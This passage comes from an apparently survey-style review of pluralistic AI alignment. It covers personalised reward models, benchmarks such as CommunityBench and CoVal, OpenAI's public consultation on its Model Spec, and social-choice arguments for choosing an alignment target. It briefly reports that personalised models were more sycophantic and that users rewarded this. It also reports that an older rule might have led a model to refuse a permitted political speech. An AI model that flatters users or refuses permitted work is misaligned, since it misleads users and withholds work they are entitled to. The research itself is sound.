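Ryan and colleagues conclude that past interactions are more useful than demographics. Past choices beat demographics by 3.9 points with the 70B model. With the 8B model the lead was 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error, and with the 3B model demographics did better by 2.7 points. Ryan and colleagues also point out that VPL beat the demographic prompt by up to 4.2 points, but only VPL had been trained on PRISM, so this gap combines the effects of the training and the information.

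Past ratings also seemed to help in PRISM-X, where participants gave an average of 52 points out of 100 to models prompted with demographics alone and 59 to models that also had a summary of the participant's earlier preferences and conversations. Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between versions of the prompt as minimal, but this seven-point gap is several times the individually tuned model's lead over the pooled one. Different participants saw each kind of prompt, so the comparison is less precise than if everyone had judged both.

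Even an accurate profile may be a poor guide to someone's ratings. *Drift* (2025) notes that PRISM's participants may not have followed their stated profiles when they judged responses. Participants in PRISM-X also found it more acceptable for a model to learn from their ratings and stated preferences (an average of 74 points out of 100) than to infer what they wanted from demographics, chat history or psychological traits (53 points).

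### Matching a population's answers

Distributional pluralism requires knowing how a population's answers are spread, but not who gave each one. GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from international surveys, records the share of people in each country who chose each option. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict these shares without training on any survey answers.

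For each question and country, a language model selects relevant characteristics, such as religion, in addition to age and gender. The method lists the possible combinations of these characteristics and estimates the size of each group from public statistics. If 20% of people are over 65 and 30% have a degree, it multiplies the two shares and estimates that 6% of the population are graduates over 65. The true share may be much lower, because older people often had less access to university. The language model discards implausible combinations, then writes several perspectives for each remaining group. The method predicts an answer from each perspective, averages the predictions within each group, and then combines the group averages.

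Wu and colleagues measured the gap between the predicted shares $P$ and the real shares $Q$ with the Jensen-Shannon distance:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M)}$$

where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A distance of zero means a perfect match.

In one test, they divided 2,088 questions into 730 for training, 167 for validation and 1,191 for testing. They kept every country's version of a question in the same part, so that a method couldn't learn the answer for France from the answer for Belgium. Their method scored between 0.270 and 0.292 with four language models, where lower is better. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the answers of several community-specific models, scored between 0.305 and 0.316. Fine-tuning on the training questions,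 as Cao and colleagues (2025) proposed, was best with one model, at 0.217, but worse with the others, reaching 0.539 with one of them.

On the full set of questions, weighting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by population. With Qwen3-14B, the distance was 0.276 with equal weights and 0.284 with population weights. This is odd because accurate predictions for each group should give the best overall estimate when weighted by group size. Wu and colleagues found that predictions were worse for larger groups, which helps explain the result. It also suggests that the method's overall estimates are better than its predictions of who holds which opinion.

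### How test scores can mislead

How researchers split a dataset into training and test data determines what the test measures. If the training data include a rater's preferences for A over B and B over C, a model can predict the preference for A over C in the test without learning anything that applies to another prompt. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by holding out whole turns from Community Alignment.

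Holding out whole conversations is stricter, but the same person can still appear in both the training and test data, so the test doesn't show how well a model would work for someone new. *PEBS* (2026) trains on data from 1,113 PRISM participants and tests on data from 278 others. Its pooled 7B reward model was right for 64.0% of pairs. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits 1,287 PRISM users equally into known and new users, and gives its method some of each new user's conversations before testing it on the user's other conversations. It also examines how evenly performance is spread across users, which average accuracy doesn't show.

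A personalised model may also learn a person's usual topics instead of their tastes. Suppose one PRISM participant asks only about religion and prefers short answers, while another asks only for recipes and prefers long ones. Personal weights would predict both people's choices, but so would a pooled model that had learned to keep answers about religion short and recipes long. Because PRISM usually has only one rater per prompt, a test on it can't show whether the choices depend on the person or the topic. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled tuning may personalise a model in this indirect way, which could help explain why individual tuning added so little in PRISM-X.

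Researchers can run a cleaner test on the Community Alignment prompts that ten or more people rated. If raters split 60–40 on every pair of responses, a model can predict more than 60% of their choices only by using information about the rater. Researchers can also predict one person's choices with another person's weights. Eldagla and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy by about 40 points for their invented users and hardly at all for real ones.

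Average accuracy can hide poor results for small groups. If a model predicts 65% of choices correctly for most people but only 50% for a group that makes up 2% of the sample, its overall accuracy is 64.7%. Reporting the worst group's accuracy would reveal the problem, but this measure is noisy. If a model's true accuracy were 65% for each of 20 groups, with 465 test pairs per group, the lowest measured accuracy would still be about 61% on average.

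Asking real people which model they prefer avoids some of these problems but introduces others. In PRISM-X, the tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. That difference in length alone would raise the odds by about 25%. The individually tuned model's odds were 46% higher in total, and its lead remained significant after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. The tuned models were also more sycophantic, and participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher. Part of the improvement may therefore be flattery that doesn't serve users well in the long run.

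### What newer benchmarks add

*CommunityBench* tests models on much smaller and more varied groups than countries. Its 12,149 items come from 6,919 Reddit communities and are divided into four tasks. In three of them, the model gets a description of a community and must pick the comment its members liked best, predict how their support was divided among several comments, or write a reply in the community's style. In the fourth, the model must identify the community from its preferences.

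The best of the 17 models picked the favourite comment 40% of the time, from an average of about four options. Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers, a difference that average scores would hide.

Distance alone is a poor measure of how well a model predicts how support was divided. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence, but it identified the most popular comment in only 10% of cases, and its rankings barely correlated with the real ones. Predicting nearly equal support for every comment could produce this pattern. For example, if 70% of a population answers yes, a model that always predicts an even split has a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.17 (using base-2 logarithms), while one that always predicts a unanimous yes has a distance of 0.41, even though it is right about the majority. A benchmark should therefore report how well an even split would score.

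The "real" shares in this benchmark are estimates. Reddit publishes each comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, so a score of 5 could come from 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes or from 100 and 95. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the upvotes and converted them into shares. People can upvote several comments, and comments posted early may attract more votes, so the shares are only a rough measure of how opinions are divided.

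Overton pluralism needs a different kind of score, because one response has to cover several views. Evaluators can list the reasonable views on a question and count how many the response includes. The coverage test by Zhang and colleagues does something similar for sets of four responses. The score depends on who writes the list. A response can also mention a view without stating it in terms its supporters would accept, so people who hold each view would have to check how it is stated.

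Other benchmarks use language models in place of raters. *PersonaLens* (2025) builds 1,500 user profiles from PRISM data and has one language model play the users while another judges how well an assistant has adapted to them. PRISM-X suggests caution about this approach. Given a participant's profile and four conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

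*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) examines whether a reward model that predicts preferences well also leads to better responses. A reward model can be accurate on existing pairs and still give high scores to poor responses when a developer tunes a language model against it. Each pair in the benchmark has one response written to meet a user's requirements and one written to violate them. The researchers rank reward models by their accuracy on these pairs, then use them to select responses and tune language models, and check whether ranking them by the quality of the resulting responses gives a similar order. But because the researchers constructed the winning and losing responses, the pairs test whether a model can follow known requirements, not whether it can infer a person's preferences from the inconsistent choices that real raters make.

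## How have such data been used to set the behaviour of deployed models?

A developer can also use raters' judgements to revise the written rules that its models are meant to follow. In August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people with its own rules, called the Model Spec. It changed some of the wording as a result, but postponed or rejected other changes that many participants wanted.

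### Comparing rankings with a written document

Participants ranked responses to prompts and explained their rankings, but did not read the Model Spec. For each prompt, OpenAI had generated three responses to reflect different realistic opinions about the best answer, and had used GPT-4o to generate a fourth.

OpenAI compared these rankings with the Spec by building the Model Spec Ranker, a language model that ranks the same four responses by how well they follow the Spec. Participants' rankings agreed with the ranker's about 80% of the time when the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking. If this figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

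The 80% figure may overstate how far people agree with the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Its rankings might have matched participants' partly because it had already learned what people like. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would help test this.

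The average agreement rate could hide a group that agreed much less often. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

### How disagreements became proposals

OpenAI used two methods to turn the largest gaps into proposed changes. In the automated method, a reasoning model studied the rankings and written reasons from cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, then drafted changes to the Spec. The ranker re-ranked the responses under each draft, and OpenAI selected the drafts that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In one version of this method, the reasoning model read large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, and in another it read one conversation at a time to find subtler problems. Both versions produced many of the same proposals.

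In the other method, a researcher read the participants' judgements and drafted the changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. In one conversation, this method showed that participants would value attention to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read everything if many more people take part.

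Both methods infer a general rule from particular answers. If most participants prefer a response that bluntly dismisses astrology, they might want models to be blunt about all pseudoscience, or they might consider astrology harmless to mock but want more tact about alternative medicine. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so it couldn't confirm that they supported the rules it had inferred from their rankings.

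### Which changes OpenAI adopted

OpenAI called some proposals clarifications, because participants wanted something the Spec's principles already implied but its wording left unclear. Other proposals would have changed a principle. OpenAI staff reviewed all of them, weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the rankings couldn't show.

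OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. In the consultation, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt public proposals to change rules with higher authority.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, gives the wording of an adopted clarification about political content. The old wording allowed general persuasive political content, provided it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. The new wording allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, with the same condition, whatever topic, politician or party it concerns. Because "general" could be read as excluding particular campaigns, a model following the old rule might have refused to write a speech supporting a named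 candidate, which the new rule clearly allows.

OpenAI set aside a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, although many participants favoured it, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals, according to OwnYourAI. The danger comes from a campaign sending millions of messages, each adapted to its reader. A ranking of four responses can't show that danger, because a participant who sees one advertisement written for retired farmers may reasonably find it harmless. OpenAI's rules for political campaigns prohibit individualised or segmented messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first.

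OpenAI deferred the proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported it, and it matched the company's earlier intentions, but OpenAI wanted to do more research and product work on safeguards first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, gives the same account of all three decisions.

OpenAI's position on erotica then changed twice. In October 2025 it said that it would allow erotic content in ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision against criticism, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025). In March 2026, seven months after the consultation, the company shelved the feature indefinitely. The proposal had wide support among participants, but it was now further from adoption than when OpenAI had deferred it. The Next Web's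 *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the reversal to opposition from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

### From a new rule to a model's behaviour

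Changing the Spec doesn't immediately change what models do. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and says that training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach a model something inconsistent with it.

Models also break rules that have been in place for some time. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, gave OpenAI's gpt-4.1 an average score of 79% for following the company's own rules. The model scored lower on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. It came out before the consultation, so the audit can't show whether the new wording had any effect. To test that, researchers would need to give the same political requests to models trained before and after the change. Model Spec Evals, which OpenAI released in March 2026, could help with this comparison. It is a set of test scenarios that covers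 as many of the Spec's statements as possible.

### How CoVal turns criteria into a score

In the consultation, OpenAI had to infer general rules from people's judgements of particular responses. CoVal, which OpenAI published in January 2026, includes criteria that participants rated from −10 to 10, and researchers can use these to score responses that no participant has seen.

Hitzig and colleagues used language models and human review to reduce the full, sometimes conflicting set of criteria (CoVal-full) to a few compatible ones (CoVal-core). They first restated every criterion as something a response should do. For example, participants gave a negative rating to hinting that poorer people are lazy, so that criterion became an instruction not to hint at this. They then merged duplicates and, for each prompt, selected up to four criteria that had the highest average ratings and didn't conflict.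 About 95% of prompts ended up with four.

The score for CoVal-full is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of } \bar r_i \times n_i^{1/4} \text{ over the criteria that the response meets}}{\text{highest achievable sum}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the mean rating of criterion $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it. Suppose the prompt about moving a mother into a care home has two criteria.

| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Fourth root of raters | Contribution |
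|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to judge the quality of a home | 6 | 16 | 2 | 12 |
| Mention a child's duty to a parent (added by one participant) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The highest possible sum is 21. A response that meets only the first criterion scores 12/21, or 57%, and one that meets only the second scores 43%. If the researchers had ignored the number of raters, the second criterion, rated by one person, would have counted for more than the first, rated by 16. If they had multiplied by the full number of raters, the first criterion would have contributed 96 points and the second only 9. The fourth root is a compromise between these extremes, though Hitzig and colleagues don't claim it is the best one.

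A criterion with a negative mean rating lowers the score of any response that meets it. If 16 people gave "tells the user what to do" an average rating of −5, a response that did so would lose 10 points.

CoVal-core has a simpler score, the share of its criteria that a response meets. A response that meets three out of four scores 75%.

In both versions, averaging can remove the disagreements that the dataset was meant to record. If eight people rate the criterion of taking a clear moral position at 10 and eight rate it at −10, the mean is zero. The criterion then adds nothing to the score in CoVal-full, as if all 16 people were indifferent, and it is unlikely to be selected for CoVal-core. Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results for subgroups or under different weightings when opinions are split. Researchers can do this with CoVal-full because it retains the range of ratings.

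### Do the scores predict what people prefer?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new participants from 31 countries. Each person ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts. The first was the response that the original participants had ranked highest. The second was that response after a language model had rewritten it up to three times, adding another of the crowd's criteria each time. The third was rewritten the same number of times, but only for general helpfulness and clarity.

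When participants preferred one of two responses, their choice had the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time. This was true for both versions of CoVal and for both returning and new participants. The researchers also averaged all participants' rankings of the responses to each prompt. The resulting order matched the order by CoVal score on 75% of pairs for CoVal-full and 76% for CoVal-core. Chance would give 50% on either measure.

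The second measure is higher because it compares the scores with the crowd's average order, whereas the first compares them with each person's choices. Suppose 70% of people prefer the more popular response in every pair. Even a score that always matched the crowd would predict only 70% of individual choices. A score that matches the crowd on 75% of pairs would predict

$$0.75 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.60$$

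of them, because it is right about 70% of people when it matches the crowd and about the other 30% when it doesn't. The 75% figure therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of people got the order they wanted.

The scores did worse on the original responses, matching the crowd's order on 61% of pairs for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core. This is surprising for two reasons. The same participants had rated the criteria after seeing those responses. The scores of those responses were also further apart, and in the follow-up study predictions were more accurate when the scores differed more.

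One possible explanation is that the follow-up was an easier test. OpenAI had written most of the original responses to express different opinions, but all three responses in the follow-up were versions of the same popular answer. People who disagree about whether a model should take sides may still agree that an answer with more evidence is better. The original crowd rankings were also noisier because they came from about 17 people per prompt. The follow-up shows that the criteria can identify improvements to an answer most people already liked, but it is weaker evidence that the criteria can predict choices between opposing views.

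### How OpenAI's models scored

Hitzig and colleagues used CoVal to compare five models: the chat and thinking versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and an internal version of GPT-5 that more often complies with harmful requests. All five scored above 50%. The thinking models did better than their chat counterparts, and the internal model scored lowest, which suggests that participants' criteria broadly favoured avoiding harm.

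In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. The four criteria in CoVal-core ask the model to:

- encourage the parent to express unconditional love
- keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions
- affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones
- provide at least three conversation starters and a short script

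GPT-5 Thinking met all four criteria, and GPT-5 Chat met the second and third. Readers can see which criteria separated the two and recalculate the result without any criterion they reject, whereas an ordinary ranking would show only which answer people preferred. Without the third criterion, for example, GPT-5 Thinking would meet all three that remain and GPT-5 Chat would meet one, so their order wouldn't change.

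The example also illustrates the researchers' warning that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants. A parent whose religion rejects same-sex relationships might mark an answer down for meeting the third criterion. That criterion also fits poorly with the second, although the core criteria are supposed to be compatible.

Length may explain part of the thinking models' lead. A longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion, and GPT-5 Thinking's answer to the parent was much longer than GPT-5 Chat's and included advice for three age groups. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training a model to maximise the score could produce wordy answers that work through a checklist. They recommend CoVal mainly for research and for diagnosing differences between models, and they don't report using it to train a deployed model.

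### Earlier experiments at OpenAI and elsewhere

OpenAI had asked for public input before. In 2023 it funded ten teams, chosen from almost 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It also ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which influenced some of the changes it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025).

One of the ten teams used bridging algorithms, which look for policies with support in several different groups. Suppose one policy has 90% support in a group that makes up 80% of participants and 20% support among the rest, which gives it 76% support overall. Another policy has 70% support in both groups. The first policy has more overall support, but a bridging algorithm would favour the second. CoVal-core selects criteria by their average ratings, so it doesn't protect smaller groups in this way. To add this protection, researchers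 would have to group the raters by demographic annotation or by how they rated the criteria.

Teddy Lee, a product manager on OpenAI's collective alignment team, described similar work by other organisations in a talk that OpenAI posted in April 2024. In its Collective Constitutional AI experiments, Anthropic invited representative groups of people to contribute to the written principles, or constitution, for its models. The Collective Intelligence Project ran alignment assemblies, in which people learn about a subject and discuss it before suggesting policies. Such discussion could address a weakness in OpenAI's consultation, whose participants judged responses without considering the wider consequences of a rule.

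### Who made the final decision

OpenAI decided which proposals to adopt. Anyone at the company can suggest a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one influence on the Spec, along with problems found during testing, changes in safety policy, and new products. LLMBase observes that the provider, not the people it surveyed, keeps the authority to decide, and that public input is more likely to affect specific behaviours than fundamental values.

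The main defence of this arrangement is that participants lacked information needed for a responsible decision. OpenAI notes that they judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot, and political content without considering large-scale manipulation. It also published the participants' judgements, so outsiders can look for preferences it overlooked.

OpenAI's own statements set a higher standard than consultation. Its *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) says that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped. In his 2024 talk, Lee said that no small group could be trusted to always make the best choices for everyone else, and he described democratic governance of AI as sharing influence over decisions. Participants in the consultation had some influence over what OpenAI considered, but they didn't choose the prompts, see the final proposals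 or vote on them. OpenAI also concedes that people may not accept the process as legitimate, because many of its steps are automated and hard for humans to interpret.

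## Can the data settle which alignment target is right?

OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people and then decided for itself which of their preferences to follow. Collecting more ratings would not remove the need for such decisions, because calculating which alignment target serves people best requires a measure of what is best, and each target implies a different one. Ratings can rule out some targets and show the drawbacks of others. To choose among those that remain, a developer also needs a view about what is fair and whose judgement counts.

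### The case for each target

The average preference counts everyone and gives strong feelings more weight than weak ones. Its best-known defence is Harsanyi's theorem that society should rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The average also suits the way developers train models. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, expects reinforcement learning to fit most easily with theories such as utilitarianism, because both involve maximising a total. This fit makes the average convenient, but doesn't make it the right target, and Gabriel objects that maximising ignores how benefits are distributed.

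A developer who follows the majority doesn't have to compare how strongly people feel. Gabriel gives two arguments for majority voting: more people live under rules they have endorsed, and each person has an equal say. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, add that voting can give more accurate answers to factual questions. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the correct answer, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time.

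That argument doesn't help with questions of value. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% preferred equal treatment across race and religion. A model that followed the larger side would overrule almost half of them because of a one-point lead.

With three or more options, there may be no majority view to follow. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. C wins a Borda count, A wins an instant runoff, and B wins under a method that discards the narrowest of the three majorities.

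The philosopher John Rawls, the best-known defender of the worst-off, imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people choosing principles for AI this way would oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose. But Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend maximising the average, arguing that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would want the highest expected utility. Whether the thought experiment supports the worst-off or the average depends on how cautious a person behind the veil should be, which ratings cannot show.

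Serving each user's own preference avoids overruling anyone. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which Gabriel discusses, can support this approach, because under it people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. The case for it is weakest for answers that affect other people, such as political messages written for a particular audience.

Stated principles are easier to inspect than thousands of ratings, and a developer can apply them to requests that no rater has seen. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences don't capture the full content of human values. It proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. Under such standards, a model that gives medical information could be required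 to give accurate answers even if users rate reassuring ones higher.

Instead of what people say and choose, AI could be aligned with what Gabriel distinguishes as what they would want if they were rational and well informed, what is good for them, or what they or their society believe is morally right. The first two aren't enough, because a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone, and theft can benefit the thief. Gabriel therefore favours principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair.

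*What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a way to collect considered values. A chatbot interviews participants about what matters in answering a particular question, such as a request for advice about abortion. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in that situation. These judgments form a moral graph, a network with an arrow from each value to one that people consider wiser. A value that few people mentioned at first can still gain influence if others judge it wiser than their own.

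### One person, several targets

PRISM shows that these targets can conflict even within one person. Kirk and colleagues found that participants' ratings of a model's qualities after a conversation correlated only weakly with how important they had called those qualities in the survey. Their ratings of how well the model performed on a quality correlated strongly with their ratings of how much that quality influenced their choice, except for safety.

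Measurement problems may explain part of the gap. Most participants rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness as very important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. Such similar answers make a correlation hard to find. Each survey answer also came from a single slider. If half the variance in each measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3.

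Kirk and colleagues suggest several other explanations, with different implications for the choice of target. Participants may have found it hard to describe their preferences in the abstract, or may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In either case, the ratings from conversations are better evidence of what participants want. Some may have favoured a provocative model because it made the study more entertaining, in which case the survey would be a better guide. Or they may have cared about safety but seen no safe response, or never raised a subject where safety mattered, and then the survey and the ratings wouldn't conflict.

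Participants also rewarded features that the survey hadn't asked about. They gave higher scores to longer responses, to lists and to responses that ended with a question. These and similar features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Even so, a developer who trained on the scores alone would have a reason to add lists and closing questions, whereas one who followed the participants' written constitutions would concentrate on the principles they often mentioned, such as factuality, professionalism and avoiding harm.

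Participants also disagreed about how important it was for a model to reflect their values. The average rating was 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26. The ratings roughly followed a bell curve, which would put about 44% of participants below 50. Some participants wrote that they wanted a model to challenge their views. Yet in PRISM-X, people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations. Someone could sincerely ask for a challenging model and still enjoy a flattering one more. A developer with data on both preferences still has to decide which one to follow.

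### Each target wins by its own measure

The earlier example with responses X, Y and Z shows why comparing targets can be circular. The table adds a policy of giving each user their favourite response, and a response V, which group A rates at 40 and group B at 50.

| | Group A (60%) | Group B (40%) | Share who rate it highest | Mean rating | Lower group rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 10 | 60% | 46 | 10 |
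| Y | 55 | 55 | 0% | 55 | 55 |
| Z | 45 | 95 | 40% | 65 | 45 |
| V | 40 | 50 | 0% | 44 | 40 |
| Each user's favourite | 70 | 95 | 100% | 80 | 70 |

If everyone must get the same response, X, Y and Z are each still best by one measure. A researcher who compares the targets by mean rating will find that the average target works best, but only because choosing that measure already assumes the average is the right target. Collecting more ratings would make each number more precise, but it wouldn't show which measure to use.

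Giving each user their favourite beats every shared response on all three measures. This is a real argument for personalisation, but it assumes that the developer knows each user's group. Suppose the developer guesses correctly with probability $p$, for both groups, and gives X to anyone who seems to belong to A and Z to anyone who seems to belong to B. The mean rating is then

$$0.6\,(45+25p) + 0.4\,(10+85p) = 31+49p$$

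This exceeds 65, the mean for Z, only if the guess is right more than 69% of the time. Personalising beats Y for the less satisfied group if the guess is right more than about 53% of the time. At 60% accuracy, then, a developer who wants the highest average should give everybody Z, while one who wants to protect the less satisfied group should personalise.

The ratings also can't test targets that don't depend on them. If raters had agreed beforehand that an assistant should mention unwelcome facts, and only V did, V would be the best choice under a target based on stated principles, despite having the lowest mean rating.

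### What ratings can settle

If the ratings do measure what matters, they rule out V. Both groups prefer Y to V, so choosing Y makes everyone better off, and any rule that respects unanimous preferences will reject V. This holds even if people use the scale differently, because it depends only on which of the two responses each person ranks higher.

Unanimity is one of the conditions in the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, which Conitzer and colleagues use to introduce social choice. Arrow considered methods that turn people's rankings into a single ranking, and required four things of them:

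- The method must work whatever rankings people have.
- It must produce a complete and consistent ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so must the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, only a dictatorship, where one person's preferences always decide the result, satisfies all four. Conitzer and colleagues say that the usual solution is to relax the last condition. A Borda count does this, so adding V can change its winner, as adding the near-copy of Y did earlier. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, X averages 1.8 points, Y 2.0, Z 1.8 and V 0.4. Y wins instead of X, so a developer who uses such a rule should remove responses like V before counting.

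Real datasets will rarely rule out a response this cleanly. In the example, everyone in a group agrees, so the group's rating applies to every member. If 17 independent raters each have a 90% chance of preferring one response to another, all 17 will prefer it only about 17% of the time. A response can have a higher average rating in every recorded group while some people in each group prefer the alternative.

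Ratings can also show which goals are achievable and what must be given up to reach them. With a mixture of X and Z, each point guaranteed to group A above the 45 it gets from Z lowers the overall mean by 0.76 points. No mixture can guarantee both groups more than about 56, so without personalising, a developer using these responses can't guarantee everybody at least 60.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general result about this trade-off for models that satisfy their assumptions, including that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of features. As a welfare floor rises, each further increase of the same size reduces average welfare by at least as much as the one before. Developers can therefore expect the first steps towards protecting people to reduce average welfare the least, but the result doesn't show how high they should set the floor.

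Varying the assumptions shows which conclusions depend on them. In the example, Z has the highest weighted average if group A gets less than 77% of the total weight, and X has the highest if A gets more. Because A makes up 60% of the raters, anyone who favors X on these grounds has to justify counting each member of A more than twice as much as each member of B. Y never has the highest weighted average, because some mixture of X and Z gives both groups slightly more than Y does.

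Some findings from real data depend less than others on the choice of alignment target. In PRISM's welfare experiment, large representative panels mostly kept their advantage on both welfare measures, so developers have a good reason to recruit widely even if they disagree about the target. But whether all-white panels did better or worse than representative ones depends on whose welfare counts.

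### What needs a further premise

Wojtowicz and colleagues note that whoever designs the system has the power to set weights and floors. They add that ordinary feedback training already assigns weights through the choice of who labels the data. They leave the question of who should make these decisions to governance.

Comparing people also requires a premise, and their ratings can be misleading about who is badly off. Gabriel draws on the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept their situation and want less. Suppose a group used to poor service gives a mediocre answer 60 points, while a group used to good service gives the same answer 40. A developer who protects the group that gives the lowest rating would favour the second group, although the first has been treated worse.

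Gabriel gives two other reasons not to take preferences at face value. People sometimes want things that harm them, because of addiction, ignorance or short-sightedness. They also have preferences about how others should live, such as about their sexuality, and counting these could restrict others' freedom. A dataset could record every such preference accurately without showing whether it deserves any weight.

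Kirk and colleagues raise similar doubts about PRISM, warning that "preference-based utilitarianism", which aligns models by satisfying preferences, may not produce individual or social well-being. For example, a participant may want a model that seems human, despite evidence that such models can do harm. One participant may want a model that argues against "woke" opinions, while another wants neutrality. Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about such disagreements before combining the ratings. They also note that people might reach different conclusions in a group discussion than when asked individually.

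Some of those affected by AI can't give ratings. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people may need to represent small children and animals, and Gabriel asks whether people not yet born should count. Recruiting more raters won't settle who counts, because researchers have to decide that before they can say whether a sample is representative.

Instead of choosing one winner, Chua and colleagues want to preserve every response that is acceptable from a legitimate cultural, historical or moral point of view, even if it isn't the most popular. This also depends on such a judgement, because someone has to decide which points of view are legitimate. They acknowledge that their study doesn't directly observe this set of responses.

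All of these problems reflect the distinction between facts and values, which Gabriel uses to argue that human data alone can't solve alignment, even in large amounts. People can be mistaken, so their choices and beliefs don't establish what a model ought to do.

The evidence is still relevant to moral disagreements, because it can give people reasons to reconsider premises they don't share. Someone might support majority rule because they expect it to produce compromises, then change their mind when they see that it picks X, which group B rates at 10. Data can also settle a dispute between people who share enough premises. For example, two developers who both accept that no group should average below 50 can use ratings to find the best way of achieving that.

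### Asking people which rule they want

The strongest reply is that researchers could also ask people about the premises. If people endorsed one target as fair, a developer could adopt it without imposing a personal view. PRISM's survey asked what qualities a model should have, but not how to settle disagreements between users. Other researchers have asked people such questions directly.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 people. Participants chose whether an AI assistant helping a group with unequal starting positions should maximise the group's total gain or give priority to the worst-off member. People who didn't know their own position chose to prioritise the worst-off member more often than people who knew theirs, and were also more likely to stand by their choice after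 learning how it would affect them.

This is evidence that people don't judge rules only by what they stand to gain. But participants had only two principles to choose from, and earlier experiments that offered more had a different result. In the 1980s, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups to agree on a principle for distributing income before anyone knew what they would earn. Most groups chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, and hardly any chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. The tasks were different, so these results don't contradict the AI studies, but participants in the AI studies might have preferred a guaranteed minimum if they had been offered one.

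Klingefjord and colleagues tested their moral graph with 500 Americans and three divisive questions. About 89% of participants said the process represented them well, and about the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. This acceptance is encouraging on subjects like abortion. But the participants judged a process they had just taken part in, without trying another, and many of them might also have called a simple vote fair.

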